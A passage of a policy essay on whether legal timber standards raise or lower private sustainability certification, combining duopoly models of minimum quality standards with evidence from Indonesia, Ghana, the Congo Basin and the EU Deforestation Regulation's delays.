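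That is a serious objection to private rules, but a weaker defence of whatever the law happens to be. Many forest laws were never chosen by the people who live under them, and under an authoritarian government those people cannot vote them out. Bartley found that companies in China could sometimes obtain FSC certificates more easily than those in democratic Indonesia, because repression hid conflicts an auditor would otherwise have seen. He still proposes that foreign companies and campaigners get involved in such countries, by supporting local enforcement, joining arguments over what the law means and strengthening the people there who want to change it. *Re-centering the State*, the book's final chapter, presents timber legality as a possible way around the limits of private standards and considers a similar approach to labour. Bartley's hope for law is therefore closer to the ratchet than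 his doubts about certification suggest, though he expects the improvement to come from domestic politics, with less help from private certifiers.

Companies have a more practical reason to want a ceiling, since meeting one standard can cost less than meeting several. An exporter whose four biggest customers each require a different $15,000 audit spends $60,000 a year. If all four accepted a single $25,000 legal audit, the exporter would save $35,000. Savings like this could decide whether exporting is worthwhile for a small producer, so a ceiling might help some of the people who suffer from unequal exchange. American technology companies make a similar case for a single national rule on AI.

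In forestry, the single rule may not be very predictable, since Chatham House describes the relevant laws in many countries as unclear and sometimes contradictory. A clear private standard could be easier to follow than several hundred forest laws. Much of the saving is also possible without a ceiling. The four customers could accept one shared audit of everything their standards have in common, and each could pay for a short extra check on anything more it wants. A ceiling would also save the cost of those extra demands, but it would lose any benefit they brought to the forest.

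## What economic models of minimum standards predict

Supporters and critics of a legal floor disagree about how leading firms will react when the law makes their competitors improve. Economists have studied this reaction with simple mathematical models, in which the floor can act as either a ratchet or a ceiling, depending on how the firms compete, what buyers can see and who moves first.

### Two firms and a floor

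Much of this work builds on *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991). In its model, two firms sell products that differ only in quality. All buyers prefer higher quality, but some will pay more for it than others. A buyer with taste t who buys a product of quality s gains t × s minus the price, and tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each buyer buys at most one unit. Quality s costs a firm s²/2 however many units it sells, so the cost is more like that of designing a safer car than of fitting each car with better parts. The firms first choose their qualities, then see each other's choice and set prices.

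The follower could copy the leader's quality but would not want to. If the products were equally good, buyers would take the cheaper one, and the firms would undercut each other until neither earned anything towards the cost of its quality. Liao (2008), in *A Note on Market Coverage in Vertical Differentiation Models with Fixed Costs*, gives the algebra. With H for the leader's quality and L for the follower's, the prices come out as

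leader's price = 2H(H − L) / (4H − L)

follower's price = L(H − L) / (4H − L).

Both prices contain the gap H − L, so they fall to zero as the two qualities meet. The leader's profit is

4H²(H − L) / (4H − L)² − H²/2.

The leader stops raising quality where a small further increase would bring in only as much revenue as it costs:

4H(4H² − 3HL + 2L²) / (4H − L)³ = H.

The left side is the extra revenue and the right side is the extra cost. The follower's condition is H²(4H − 7L) / (4H − L)³ = L. Without a floor, solving the two equations gives qualities of about H = 0.253 and L = 0.048.

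If the government sets a floor of 0.08, the follower moves up to exactly that level. If the leader stayed at 0.253, the left side of its condition would be 0.260 and the right side 0.253, so raising quality would increase its profit. The two sides are equal again at a quality of about 0.260.

| | No floor | Floor of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's quality | 0.253 | 0.260 |
| Follower's quality | 0.048 | 0.080 |
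| Leader's price | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Follower's price | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Leader's profit | 0.0244 | 0.0190 |
| Follower's profit | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |
| Buyers who buy nothing | 21% | 19% |

In Ronnen's model, the leader already met the standard but raises its quality to stay ahead of a rival whose quality has moved closer. The gap still narrows, price competition intensifies, and the leader ends up selling a better product at a lower price.

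The leader has only a weak incentive to improve, however. Its quality rises by 2.5 per cent, while the follower's rises by about two-thirds. If the leader had kept its quality at 0.253 instead of raising it to 0.260, its profit would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower. A small cost that the model leaves out, such as that of redesigning the product, could cancel the increase.

If the floor is set too high, above roughly 0.096, the follower can't cover its costs and leaves the market. The leader then has a monopoly. Its most profitable quality is 0.25, slightly below its original quality, and half of potential buyers buy nothing.

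Support for a floor depends a good deal on whether it removes poor producers or improves them. In the ratchet that Cashore and Stone expect in the timber trade, law-abiding sawmills gain because the floor removes illegal competitors. In Ronnen's ratchet, the weaker competitor stays and improves, which costs the leader more than a fifth of its profit in this example. The leader would therefore lobby against the law, though it would raise its quality once the law had passed.

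### When firms choose quantities instead of prices

*Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) changes one assumption by having firms decide how much to produce after they choose their qualities, with the market then setting the price. Under this kind of competition, a mild floor always reduces total welfare, the combined gains of buyers and firms.

The change reverses the effect on welfare, but the leader still raises its quality. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, rederive Valletti's results for a simple cost function and find that the leader raises its quality by no more than about 5.5 per cent of the follower's increase. With the same tastes and costs as before, their equations give qualities of 0.252 for the leader and 0.090 for the follower without a floor. A floor of 0.12 raises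 the leader's quality to just 0.253. Buyers gain about 0.0031 in total, while the two firms lose 0.0044.

Firms that hold back output already keep prices up, so they have less reason to make their products very different in quality. A minimum standard that makes the products more similar therefore does less to lower prices relative to quality, and fewer people buy. Napel and Oldehaver add that a minimum standard can make it harder for the firms to collude on output, and that this benefit may outweigh the loss.

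Welfare in these calculations covers only the people who make and buy the product. If higher quality also reduces environmental damage, a floor could lower welfare in Valletti's sense and still be worth having. His result is a reason to consider a floor's harm to producers and buyers, but it doesn't support the idea that leaders lower their quality to the minimum.

### A leader that loses customers

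Garella (2003), in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, finds something much closer to a ceiling when buyers care about brand as well as quality. Each buyer prefers one of the two brands to some degree, and the firm that can improve its product more cheaply becomes the leader.

In one of Garella's examples, quality costs the follower twice as much as it costs the leader, and brand attachment is strong enough that the leader's best quality is

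(1 − the follower's quality) / 2.

Because of the minus sign, the leader chooses a lower level when a floor raises the follower's. Without a floor, the leader chooses 4/9 (0.444) and the follower 1/9 (0.111). With a floor of 1/6 (0.167), the leader drops to 5/12 (0.417).

The leader lowers its quality because it has fewer customers to pay for it. A given level of quality costs the same however many customers a firm has, so each improvement is worth more to a firm with a larger market share. Once the rival improves, the leader's share falls from 66.7 to 62.5 per cent, and its last increment of quality no longer covers its cost. In Ronnen's model, the leader had a stronger reason to stay well ahead in quality, since only the difference in quality protected it from a price war. In this model, brand loyalty already provides some protection.

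Average quality can fall too. The simple average of the two firms' quality rises from 0.278 to 0.292, but the average weighted by sales falls from 0.333 to 0.323 because some customers have moved to the follower's product, which is still lower in quality. The leader's original customers may also be worse off, which does not happen in Ronnen's model.

The number of firms also matters. Garella notes that some earlier results with three firms resembled this one. In Pezzino's model, by contrast, three firms compete in quantities, and the floor raises average quality but lowers total welfare when all the firms are domestic. We therefore cannot tell from the existence of a floor alone whether its effect will be positive or negative.

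### Quality that buyers cannot see

In the examples so far, buyers knew exactly what quality they were getting. But a retailer looking at two planks cannot tell which came from the better-managed forest, and if nobody can, the leader has no reason to exceed the floor. In the first example, the leader spends 0.034 to provide a quality of 0.260 and would spend 0.003 to provide quality at the floor. If buyers would pay the same either way, dropping to the floor would save the leader about 0.031, which is more than its entire profit of 0.019.

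The leader could not keep that saving for long. Once buyers believe both products are at the floor, they see them as identical, and price competition removes the revenue needed to cover even the lower cost, so at most one firm can survive. Buehler and Schuett (2014), in *Certification and minimum quality standards when some consumers are uninformed*, study the less extreme case in which some buyers observe quality and others don't. In their model, both profits and welfare would be higher if the firms could commit to better quality than they choose when unregulated. A floor forces part of that improvement but makes the products more alike, which intensifies competition and may keep a second firm from entering. Certification leaves firms free to choose their quality.

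This is a reason to keep certification after a floor takes effect. The floor deals with the worst products, and the certificate shows buyers which products exceed the floor when they could not otherwise tell. A legal label that buyers mistake for a sustainability label would hide that difference.

Even a floor below the quality of anything on sale can affect the leader. In another of Garella's examples, buyers know the leader's quality but are unsure about a new entrant's. A low legal minimum rules out the worst quality they feared from the entrant, so they expect more of it. The leader's reputation becomes less of an advantage and it lowers its quality, while the entrant raises its own. The furniture retailer who stopped buying certified wood was reacting to the same kind of reassurance. If buyers are equally unsure about both firms, though, a low floor can lead both to improve.

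### Leaders who act before the law

A floor usually takes years to write, and large firms know that it is coming. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, modeled a market in which the leading firm can commit to a quality level before the government sets the standard. In their model, this commitment leads the regulator to choose a weaker standard, and welfare falls. They concluded that admired corporate self-regulation may do less good than it seems, and warned against long delays between passing a law that calls for a standard and setting that standard.

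In the first example, a regulator who wanted the largest total gain for buyers and firms would set the floor at about 0.096, the highest that the follower can survive. The leader would respond with a quality of 0.264 and earn 0.0159. Suppose instead that the leader commits to 0.24 in advance, perhaps by building a plant that it cannot easily upgrade. The follower now has a closer rival, so the highest floor it can survive is about 0.094. The regulator sets that floor, and the leader earns slightly more, 0.0161.

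The leader gains a little by choosing lower quality, and that quality is also below the 0.253 it would have chosen if no law had been coming. This is displacement, but comparing the leader's practice just before and just after the law would not reveal it, because the leader had already cut back by then.

Moving early can also lead to a stricter rule. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003), by the economist Thomas Lyon, who helped model strategic weakening, gives the example of the American chemical company DuPont. DuPont was the world's leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol called for halving CFC production by 1999. After new scientific evidence appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs altogether, and in 1990 governments amended the treaty to end production by 2000. Many people credited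 DuPont's promise with the stricter treaty. The company was ahead in developing substitutes, so the ban moved its customers from a product with thin margins to a more profitable one.

The two cases differ in what the regulator learns. In the numerical example, the regulator already knows everyone's costs and adjusts the floor to what the leader has done. Governments learned from DuPont's promise that replacing CFCs was cheaper than they had thought. A leader's early move is therefore more likely to raise a floor when officials are unsure what is feasible, and when the leader would profit from making its competitors follow.

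### Why firms exceed the law

Lyon doubts that green customers explain much of why firms exceed legal minimums. He gives more weight to firms' hopes of preventing regulation or shaping it in their favour. After the poison gas disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, the American chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme partly to avoid excessive government intervention. The aluminium company Alcoa supported mandatory climate legislation and wanted it to give credit for the 22.5 per cent cut in emissions Alcoa had already made.

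Savings don't seem to be enough either. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, worked with Dow Chemical on a Michigan plant, cutting toxic emissions by 37 per cent and saving $5.6 million a year. The group then approached 65 other firms, and none accepted.

Pressure from local communities and activists can also push firms beyond a legal minimum. Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, studied 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and the American states of Washington and Georgia. Over about three decades, tighter regulation and political pressure had greatly reduced the mills' pollution and brought the worst performers closer to the best. Most mills had still gone beyond the law in several ways. Pressure from local communities and environmental activists, along with the attitudes of each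 mill's managers, explained the remaining differences between mills, while regulation did not. The researchers called this outside pressure a "social license", meaning the demands a firm must meet to be tolerated, whether or not they are in the law. Cost limited how far the mills went.

The pulp market differs greatly from Ronnen's because most of the people who suffer from a mill's pollution are not its customers. A firm may therefore exceed the floor without any price premium if its neighbours can see what it does and make trouble for it. Volden and Wiseman (2012) model this possibility in *Governmental Regulation and Self-Regulation*. In their model, the government cannot enforce its standard effectively, and a firm deciding whether to ignore, meet or exceed the standard has to consider how interest groups and politicians will react.

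The pulp study counts against the idea that tightening the law must make leading firms stop at the minimum. But its sample of fourteen mills was small. The researchers also had no identical group of unregulated mills, so they could not show how clean the best mills would have become if the law had never tightened.

### Conditions to look for in the evidence

Four conditions make a ratchet more likely, and each is something a researcher can check.

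1. People outside the firm can see quality above the floor. A buyer or an independent auditor should be able to tell two legal producers apart without taking either's word for it.
2. Buyers pay for the difference, through higher prices or more orders. Where they don't, as seems to be the case for AI safety, somebody else has to make falling back expensive, as the pulp mills' neighbours did.
3. The leader cannot weaken the rule. The evidence for this lies in the years before the law takes effect, when the leader might have cut its own standards or persuaded the drafters to lower theirs.
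4. Firms remain free to exceed the floor. If the law in Ronnen's model fixed both products at 0.08, the firms would have only price left to compete on, and neither could recover its costs.

These four conditions do not guarantee a ratchet. Garella's first example meets them all, yet the leader lowers its quality because it has lost customers to an improved rival. Market shares are therefore also worth checking. If certified producers lose sales to newly legal ones and then lower their standards, Garella's model describes the trade better than Ronnen's. Ronnen's model fits better if certified producers lose part of their price advantage and respond by improving.

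## Whether timber legality checks displaced sustainability certification

Indonesia is the best place to look for displacement because it adopted legality checks earlier and took them further than any other country. In 2024 it was still the only country issuing timber licences under an agreement with the European Union, according to *How effective is the EU's marquee policy to reduce the illegal timber trade?*, a survey of the research by the environmental news service Mongabay. A licence spares importers the work of checking legality, so a sustainability certificate is useful to them only as evidence of good forestry. If European buyers wanted only proof of legality, Indonesian companies should have begun to give up their certificates.

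### Certified forest in Indonesia

In Cashore's collection, Pohnan and Stone expected Indonesia's mandatory legality verification system, the SVLK, to give the industry a baseline of legal forestry, helped by laws that were reasonably strict on paper. They also warned of a "ratcheting down" if people came to treat legality as enough.

Sustainability certification grew in Indonesia between 2007 and 2019. Zeitlin and Overdevest report that in 2007, before the country began negotiating with the EU, five of its forest operations held FSC certificates, covering 739,368 hectares. By March 2019 there were 34, covering 2,539,000 hectares, more than three times the area. The Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), the other large international scheme, started in Indonesia in 2014 and covered 3.9 million hectares by the end of 2018. Some forests may hold both certificates, so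 adding the two areas could count some land twice.

These figures rule out a collapse in certified area, but they don't rule out displacement. Licensing began only in 2016, near the end of the period, and two figures twelve years apart cannot show whether the certified area was still growing in 2019 or had already started to shrink. Zeitlin and Overdevest thought that growth worldwide appeared to have peaked.

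European enforcement was also weak for most of those years. EU authorities imposed 5 penalties under the Timber Regulation in the second half of 2017 and 65 in a similar period of 2018. While importers risked little by buying unlicensed wood, a licence was worth less to them, and they had less reason to accept it in place of a certificate. If licensing did displace certification, it therefore probably did so late, shortly before the figures end.

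The evidence doesn't show how much Indonesian forest would have been FSC-certified without the SVLK. If the area would have reached 3.5 million hectares by 2019, the legality system reduced it by almost a million hectares, even though the total more than tripled. If it would have reached only 1.5 million, the system added about a million. Choosing between these guesses would require comparing Indonesia with a country that has similar forests and customers but no licences. Zeitlin and Overdevest used documents and more than 100 interviews, which are better for understanding people's motives than for measuring a policy's effects.

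Their evidence on motives is still useful. More foreign customers, including Japanese firms, were asking Indonesian companies for FSC wood. Japan's law on legal timber, passed in 2016, does not fine companies that ignore it, so at least some of these customers seem to have wanted more than protection from prosecution. But international donors and environmental groups also paid for training and helped companies with the cost of certification, and certification funded this way is weak evidence of what buyers want.

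The kind of forest matters too. The average FSC-certified operation shrank from about 148,000 hectares in 2007 to about 75,000 in 2019, so the newcomers were generally smaller. Oliver's *FLEGT licensed & VPA partner timber products trade trends* reports that industrial plantations supplied 44 per cent of Indonesian logs in 2010 and 74 per cent in 2020. The share from forest concessions fell from 13 to 8 per cent, and the share from land clearance fell from 32 to 1 per cent. The national total could have risen because certification spread through plantations, even if companies in natural forest were dropping it. That would be a serious loss, since careful logging has the most to protect in natural forest.

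### What buyers asked for

White (2018), in *EU voluntary private sector timber procurement policies & the role of FLEGT licensing*, looked for signs in purchasing policies that European buyers had come to accept legality as good enough. The study was done for the FLEGT Independent Market Monitor, an EU-funded programme that tracks how the timber agreements affect trade. It assessed 65 sources of influence on company purchasing policies, including trade associations, campaign groups, rating systems and government guidance. Over 70 per cent explicitly supported some form of forest certification, while only about 40 per cent supported FLEGT licensing or the agreements behind it.

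The sample was skewed towards certification, because 12 of the 65 sources were certification or verification schemes. Excluding them narrows the gap but does not close it. Even if all 12 had backed certification and none had backed licensing, about 64 per cent of the remaining 53 would still have supported certification, while about 49 per cent would have supported licensing.

More seriously, White counted recommendations, not purchases. The study covered the written policies of 20 large European companies but included only eight interviews, and it relied mostly on documents in English. It had no earlier survey for comparison, so it cannot show whether support for certification was rising or falling. Many companies saw licensed wood as unproven, or could not get it because it came from a single country. Their preference for certificates might fade as licences become more familiar.

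Another survey for the same programme in 2018, covering about 150 companies in seven European countries, found that the licensing system was running smoothly and making Indonesian wood easier to import, Global Wood Markets Info reported. But a few of the studies in Mongabay's survey concluded that exporters needed both the mandatory legality papers and a voluntary certificate to meet market demand. Having both is expensive for a sawmill, and the need for both would be hard to explain if its European customers had accepted one in place of the other.

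Governments were also important customers. The EU's 2003 Action Plan created demand for standards stricter than the legal minimum by promoting sustainable public purchasing alongside its legality agreements. In 2015, FSC credited the plan with contributing to its own success in Europe. A growing number of EU countries accepted certificates as proof that wood was sustainable, and FSC found that this helped persuade private buyers to ask for them too. White cites a 2013 study that found central government policy influenced, directly or indirectly, between 20 and 40 per cent of British timber sales.

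That demand depends on how governments write their purchasing rules. The FLEGT Independent Market Monitor later called for wider recognition of licences in procurement policy, and also hoped to build on what licensing and certification had in common. If a ministry accepts a licence wherever it used to require a sustainability certificate, suppliers lose a reason to get certified, even if its officials have nothing against certification.

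### How certification schemes adapted to the law

Under the EU Timber Regulation, an importer may use a certificate as evidence of legality only if the scheme behind it meets four conditions, which NEPCon's *How forest certification systems meet the EUTR requirements* (2019) sets out:

- The scheme's published standard covers all the relevant law of the country of harvest.
- A third party checks compliance at least once a year, including by visiting the site.
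- The scheme can trace the wood at every point in the supply chain before it reaches the European market.
- Its controls keep out wood that is illegal or of unknown origin.

Soon after the regulation became law, Europe's timber trade federation hired consultants to compare the certification schemes with it, and they found that none fully complied. FSC and PEFC then added trade and customs law to their standards and began to give customers details of the species and origin of certified products from high-risk countries. FSC also barred companies from using its trademark if they had handled no certified goods since their last audit. It launched an online platform for checking whether the volumes reported by buyers and sellers matched, and a programme for testing the species and origin of wood samples (Zeitlin and Overdevest).

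Some of these changes required companies to investigate the uncertified wood in FSC products more carefully. Few shoppers would have known that a product labelled "FSC Mix" can contain wood from uncertified forests as long as the company has found a low risk that the wood came from an unacceptable source. Illegal logging is one of five kinds of unacceptable source, along with violations of traditional and civil rights, damage to forests of high conservation value, the conversion of natural forest, and genetically modified trees. FSC therefore has its own minimum standard below its main one.

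NEPCon, since renamed Preferred by Nature, judged the revised schemes by comparing their documents with the law. It visited no forests and earns money from certification, so its work is better evidence of what the rules say than of what auditors do. American court cases give reason for caution, because the main suppliers held some kind of FSC certificate in all the recent prosecutions for importing illegal wood that Zeitlin and Overdevest examined.

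The law led certification schemes to change their rules so they could keep their customers. This is a modest example of a legal minimum raising private standards, though only for part of what certification covers. The new rules made it harder to pass off illegal wood as certified, but they did not require foresters to cut fewer trees or leave more habitat.

### Ghana and the Congo Basin

Ghana came closest to Indonesia in building a licensing system, but took even longer. Zeitlin and Overdevest found that the joint committee overseeing its agreement gave Ghanaian campaigners a place to raise problems. Regular progress reviews produced new action plans setting out what each side had to correct. The researchers expected Ghana to start issuing licences in 2021, but Mongabay's 2024 survey still listed only Indonesia as issuing them.

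This delay makes Ghana a useful contrast. Ghanaian companies had to prepare for stricter tracking, while their European customers still had to investigate the origin of what they bought, so a certificate could still help them. If certification had weakened in Ghana during those years, licences could not have been the cause, although the cost of preparing for them might have been. Comparing certificate renewals in Ghana and Indonesia after 2016 could help separate the two effects, if the comparison allowed for differences between the countries' forests and industries.

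In the Congo Basin, sustainability certification also competes with private certificates of legality, such as OLB, which the inspection firm Bureau Veritas runs. Its auditors check a logging company's forestry in the field and how it traces its wood, as White describes, but the standard they apply is legality. OLB and FSC are both voluntary, and a company can show either to the same European importer. An importer who mainly fears prosecution may be content with OLB, which is easier to get, so legality checks could displace sustainability certification here without any government issuing a licence.

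FSC certification was still in use in 2015, when FSC reported that its certificates covered almost 5.5 million hectares in four of the six countries whose agreements with the EU were in force. The figure comes from an interested party, and a single figure can't show whether the certified area was rising or falling.

A 2012 trial in the Republic of Congo is more revealing. The government tested 20 logging companies against the legal requirements of its agreement. According to FSC, the country's two FSC-certified companies both passed, but only one of the other 18 did. Two is a tiny sample, and the certified companies may simply have been better run from the start. Still, the legal requirements were demanding in practice, since 17 of the 18 uncertified companies failed. The new law required little beyond what the two certified companies were already doing, so it gave them little reason to drop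 FSC. A company further from compliance might well spend its money on meeting the legal requirements first and never get certified.

Whether legality checks displace certification depends largely on whether a company has to pay for both audits. FSC wrote the legal requirements of the Cameroonian and Congolese agreements into its national standards, and in 2013 it asked the authorities in both countries to recognise certification to those standards as proof of legality. Both requests were still pending in March 2015. Recognition would let one audit serve both purposes, whereas a company that has to pay for two and needs to save money can cancel only the voluntary one.

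In one case in Congo, private certification improved how the government behaved. In late 2014 a certifier suspended one of an FSC-certified company's certificates, partly because of two problems the company did not control. The authorities had given a safari operator a permit to hunt in the company's forest against its wishes, and they had been slow to agree on how to run patrols meant to prevent illegal activity there. After the suspension became public, the ministry acted on both problems. This account comes from FSC and reflects well on it. The suspension worked because the certifier was enforcing more than the state was. If the company had held only proof of legality, an auditor might have had no grounds to object to a permit the authorities had issued.

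### Illegal logging and trade

Losing some certificates could be acceptable if the law improved the much larger area of uncertified forest. Jonsson, Giurca and colleagues (2015) reviewed the early studies for the European Forest Institute in *Assessment of the EU Timber Regulation and FLEGT Action Plan*. They found that laws against illegal timber tended to reduce illegal imports into the countries that passed them and to raise the price of legal imports from the same sources. Cashore and Stone's law-abiding sawmill owners had hoped for such higher prices. But the reviewers could not say whether illegal logging itself had fallen, because loggers might have sold the wood at home or to countries without such laws.

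Later research did not settle the question. Mongabay based its survey on a systematic review by Fredy David Polo-Villanueva and colleagues. The review covered studies published or accepted by July 2020 and narrowed 170 articles to 33 with evidence on the effects of the agreements. Of these, 28 relied entirely on qualitative material such as interviews and survey responses. Only one had a comparison group. The review excluded reports by consultants and think tanks, some of which seemed more positive.

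Only three of the 33 studies covered illegal logging. A 2021 study of Cameroon, Ghana and Indonesia concluded that the agreements had helped reduce it. The study found a clear reduction in illegal industrial timber among exports but only a marginal one on domestic markets, which is a serious limit because most of the wood produced in Indonesia and Ghana is sold at home. A 2020 study concluded that Indonesia's system, the SVLK, had helped eradicate illegal logging, while a 2016 study concluded that the system was ineffective against illegal timber from community forests on Java. None of the three had a comparison group, so they can't separate the effects of the agreements from those of other changes in the same years.

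The evidence on the forest itself is even thinner. Two Indonesian studies reported better conditions for sustainable management, but the reviewers called these results vague. Five studies examined local people's rights to use the forest and generally found that the agreements had weakened those rights by prioritizing international interests.

The study with a comparison group, published in 2018, used trade data to compare the volume of timber Cameroon exported to the EU with the exports of a counterfactual country without an agreement. This is the right kind of design, but it measured trade, not certification. The reviewers concluded from the literature as a whole that the agreements had contributed to a fall in the volume of timber exported from partner countries to the EU. Exporters tended to turn to less demanding markets, and European importers to countries without agreements. The International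 Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO) recorded an 18 per cent increase in the value of partner countries' exports to the EU in 2021, but this does not refute the reviewers' conclusion, because value can rise with prices and the increase followed a fall in the first year of the pandemic.

This shift in trade could displace certification indirectly. A company that stops selling to Europe because the legal paperwork is too expensive also loses the customers most likely to ask for an FSC certificate. It may then let its certificate lapse, even if no buyer mistook a legality label for a sustainability label. FSC warned of part of this danger in 2015, saying that the Timber Regulation might further reduce Europe's demand for tropical wood while demand grew in China and India, which did not have the same legal requirements.

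The European Commission's *Fitness Check on Regulation (EU) No 995/2010* (2021) evaluated the Timber Regulation and the licensing scheme together. Mongabay reports that it estimated the EU and its member states had spent about €1.5 billion, or nearly €90 million a year, on negotiating and carrying out the agreements since 2004. According to the trade magazine TTJ, the initial findings were that both laws had failed to achieve key aims. The Commission considered abolishing the licences.

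Fern, an environmental group that supports the agreements, objected to this in *FLEGT 'Fitness Check'* (2021), complaining that few people had responded to the evaluation and that 79 per cent of those who did were European. The complaint is fair, since the agreements were supposed to change forestry in Africa, Asia and Latin America. But more replies would not have supplied a comparison group, and the spending total is not evidence of what would have happened in the forests without the agreements. Lukas Giessen, who supervised the systematic review, told Mongabay that reforms of whole governments might need another 10 to 20 years before anyone could assess them properly. He may be right, but then neither the programme's supporters nor its critics can claim much yet.

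### Causes older than the legality checks

Certification was scarce in the tropics before legality checks could have displaced it. Brown and colleagues cited an estimate that nearly all certified forest was in temperate countries. That estimate dates from 2008 at the latest, a year before Indonesia introduced the SVLK and eight years before it issued a licence. A decade later, Europe and North America still had the vast majority of certified forest. To attribute this imbalance to legality checks, one would have to show that the tropics would have caught up without them.

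Cost is part of the explanation. Sustainable forestry can require extra investment, as FSC acknowledges, and it pays only if customers want to buy the products. Indonesia's certified area grew with donors' help, which suggests that sales alone did not always cover the expense. Audits are most burdensome for small producers, whom FSC has tried to help with group certificates and grants. The Indonesian state offered some subsidies for legality certificates, but Setyowati and McDermott found that smallholders and small businesses were still at a disadvantage in obtaining them.

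Demand was weak as well. Certified wood made up an estimated 10 to 15 per cent of tropical timber imports in France, 5 to 10 per cent in Italy and 2.5 to 7.5 per cent in Spain, according to an assessment for IDH, a Dutch organisation that promotes sustainable trade, reported by Global Wood Markets Info. These estimates are indirect because the researchers had no direct data on trade in certified wood. Even so, the shares are far below the level of support that White found in purchasing guidance. Licences cannot explain much of the weak demand, because only Indonesian wood could carry one and the same buyers were also reluctant to buy certified wood from Africa or Brazil.

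Europe's influence over tropical producers was shrinking for other reasons. *FLEGT Voluntary Partnership Agreements 2.0* (2021) warned that the EU's share of the global timber market had fallen so far that easier access to the EU market was no longer enough to keep producers negotiating. Certifiers depend on many of the same customers. Large companies had also begun to shift their attention from certified timber to deforestation. More than 470 had promised to remove deforestation from their supply chains, which for many of them meant palm oil, beef and soy as well as wood. White quotes a delegate at a timber conference who asked whether certification alone was "achieving little". The EU's later deforestation rule grew out of the same change in priorities.

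Legality checks may still have displaced some certification, but a lapsed certificate in the tropics has several possible explanations, and the number of certificates alone cannot show which is right. A better test would follow the concessions in Indonesia's natural forest that held certificates in 2016, alongside similar concessions in countries without licences. Researchers would ask the companies that gave up their certificates why they did, and which customers had stopped asking for them. They would also have to inspect the forest, because a company may log just as carefully after dropping its certificate, or less carefully while keeping it.

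## Whether the legal minimum for timber rose or fell over time

In 2023 the European Union raised its minimum standard for imported wood, at least on paper, by requiring it to be deforestation-free as well as legal. But among producer countries, Brazil had pardoned much illegal forest clearing in 2012, and Indonesia's trade ministry had tried in 2020 to stop requiring legality papers for wood exports.

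### What the Deforestation Regulation adds to legality

Under the Timber Regulation, wood could enter Europe if loggers had harvested it legally. The European Union replaced it with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2023), usually called the Deforestation Regulation. Under the new regulation, a product must be deforestation-free, its producers must have obeyed the relevant law of the country of production, and the importer must have filed a due diligence statement. The regulation covers wood, cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soya, and many products made from them.

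Goods count as "deforestation-free" only if the land that produced them did not lose its forest to agriculture after 31 December 2020. If a farmer turned forest into a cocoa plot in 2022 with a valid permit, the cocoa is legal, but Europe will not accept it. A neighbour who cleared land in 2018 passes the date test but still fails if national law forbids farming there.

The harvest must also not have degraded the forest since the cut-off date. The regulation defines degradation as a change in the type of forest, such as turning natural forest into a plantation or into land with only scattered trees. This narrows the gap that Forest Trends described in 2013, when wood from converted natural forest could still count as legal. But the test is much weaker than a sustainability certifier's. A company with a permit to cut too many trees can pass if the forest grows back naturally. Wood from Cameroon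 would not fail just because the legal rate of logging there is excessive.

Importers must give the location of every plot that supplied the goods, in latitude and longitude to at least six decimal places, which is precise enough to pick out a single tree. One point is enough for a plot of up to four hectares. Larger plots need a boundary outline, except for cattle, where the importer gives the location of each place where the animals were kept. Any deforestation on a plot after the cut-off date disqualifies everything grown there.

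European officials can compare these coordinates with satellite images and with a map of the world's forests in 2020, which the EU's research centre made for this purpose. This lets them check the forest themselves, whereas checking a timber licence meant trusting a long chain of Indonesian paperwork. Satellite images still don't show whether the company paid its taxes or villagers agreed to the logging, and a dishonest exporter could give the coordinates of a compliant plot for goods from somewhere else.

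The importer's due diligence follows the same three steps as under the Timber Regulation. An importer may sell the goods only if the remaining risk is negligible, and must first submit the statement to an EU database. Each year, national authorities must check at least 1 per cent of firms that buy from low-risk countries, 3 per cent for standard-risk countries and 9 per cent for high-risk ones. Most importers could therefore go years without an inspection.

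A FLEGT licence satisfies only the legality condition. An Indonesian licence shows that the wood meets Indonesian law, which may permit the conversion of natural forest. The importer of licensed wood must still give coordinates, show that the harvest caused no deforestation or degradation, and file a statement. Sustainability certificates can serve as supporting evidence, but they don't exempt anyone from these requirements.

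### Three start dates

EU legislators have postponed the regulation twice, as Mondaq's *EU Legislator's Amendment To The EUDR* recounts.

| Version of the law | Large and medium firms | Micro and small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2023 | 30 December 2024 | 30 June 2025 |
| Amended December 2024 | 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
| Amended December 2025 | 30 December 2026 | 30 June 2027 |

Small timber firms that the Timber Regulation already covered have to start complying on the same date as large ones. The European Commission proposed the first delay in October 2024, after requests from governments and industries around the world. A year later it cited technical problems with the database, while businesses and several member states asked for more time.

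The second amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025), also reduced the work of complying. Only the first firm to place a product on the European market now has to carry out due diligence. Firms further down the supply chain keep records of their direct suppliers and customers. Very small producers in low-risk countries can file a single simplified declaration and may give a postal address instead of coordinates, according to a summary by the software company APA Engineering. *Deforestation Regulation Officially Postponed Again* (Nawaro, 2026) notes that legislators also removed books, newspapers and other printed products from the law.

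They told the Commission to look for further simplifications by April 2026. The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) appeared in May and recommended no more changes to the main text, partly to give companies a stable set of rules. It estimated that all the measures since 2023 would cut companies' annual compliance costs by about 75 per cent.

Sahai (2026) reports in *European deforestation regulations and the future of Indian exports* that in July the Commission removed leather, hides and retreaded tyres from the list of products and added soluble coffee and some palm oil derivatives, and that importers of the added products have until 30 December 2027 to comply. In November the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling's *11 nyheter på EU:s hållbarhetsagenda* reported that the Commission had opened proceedings against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and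 Poland because they had not named or notified the authorities that would enforce the law.

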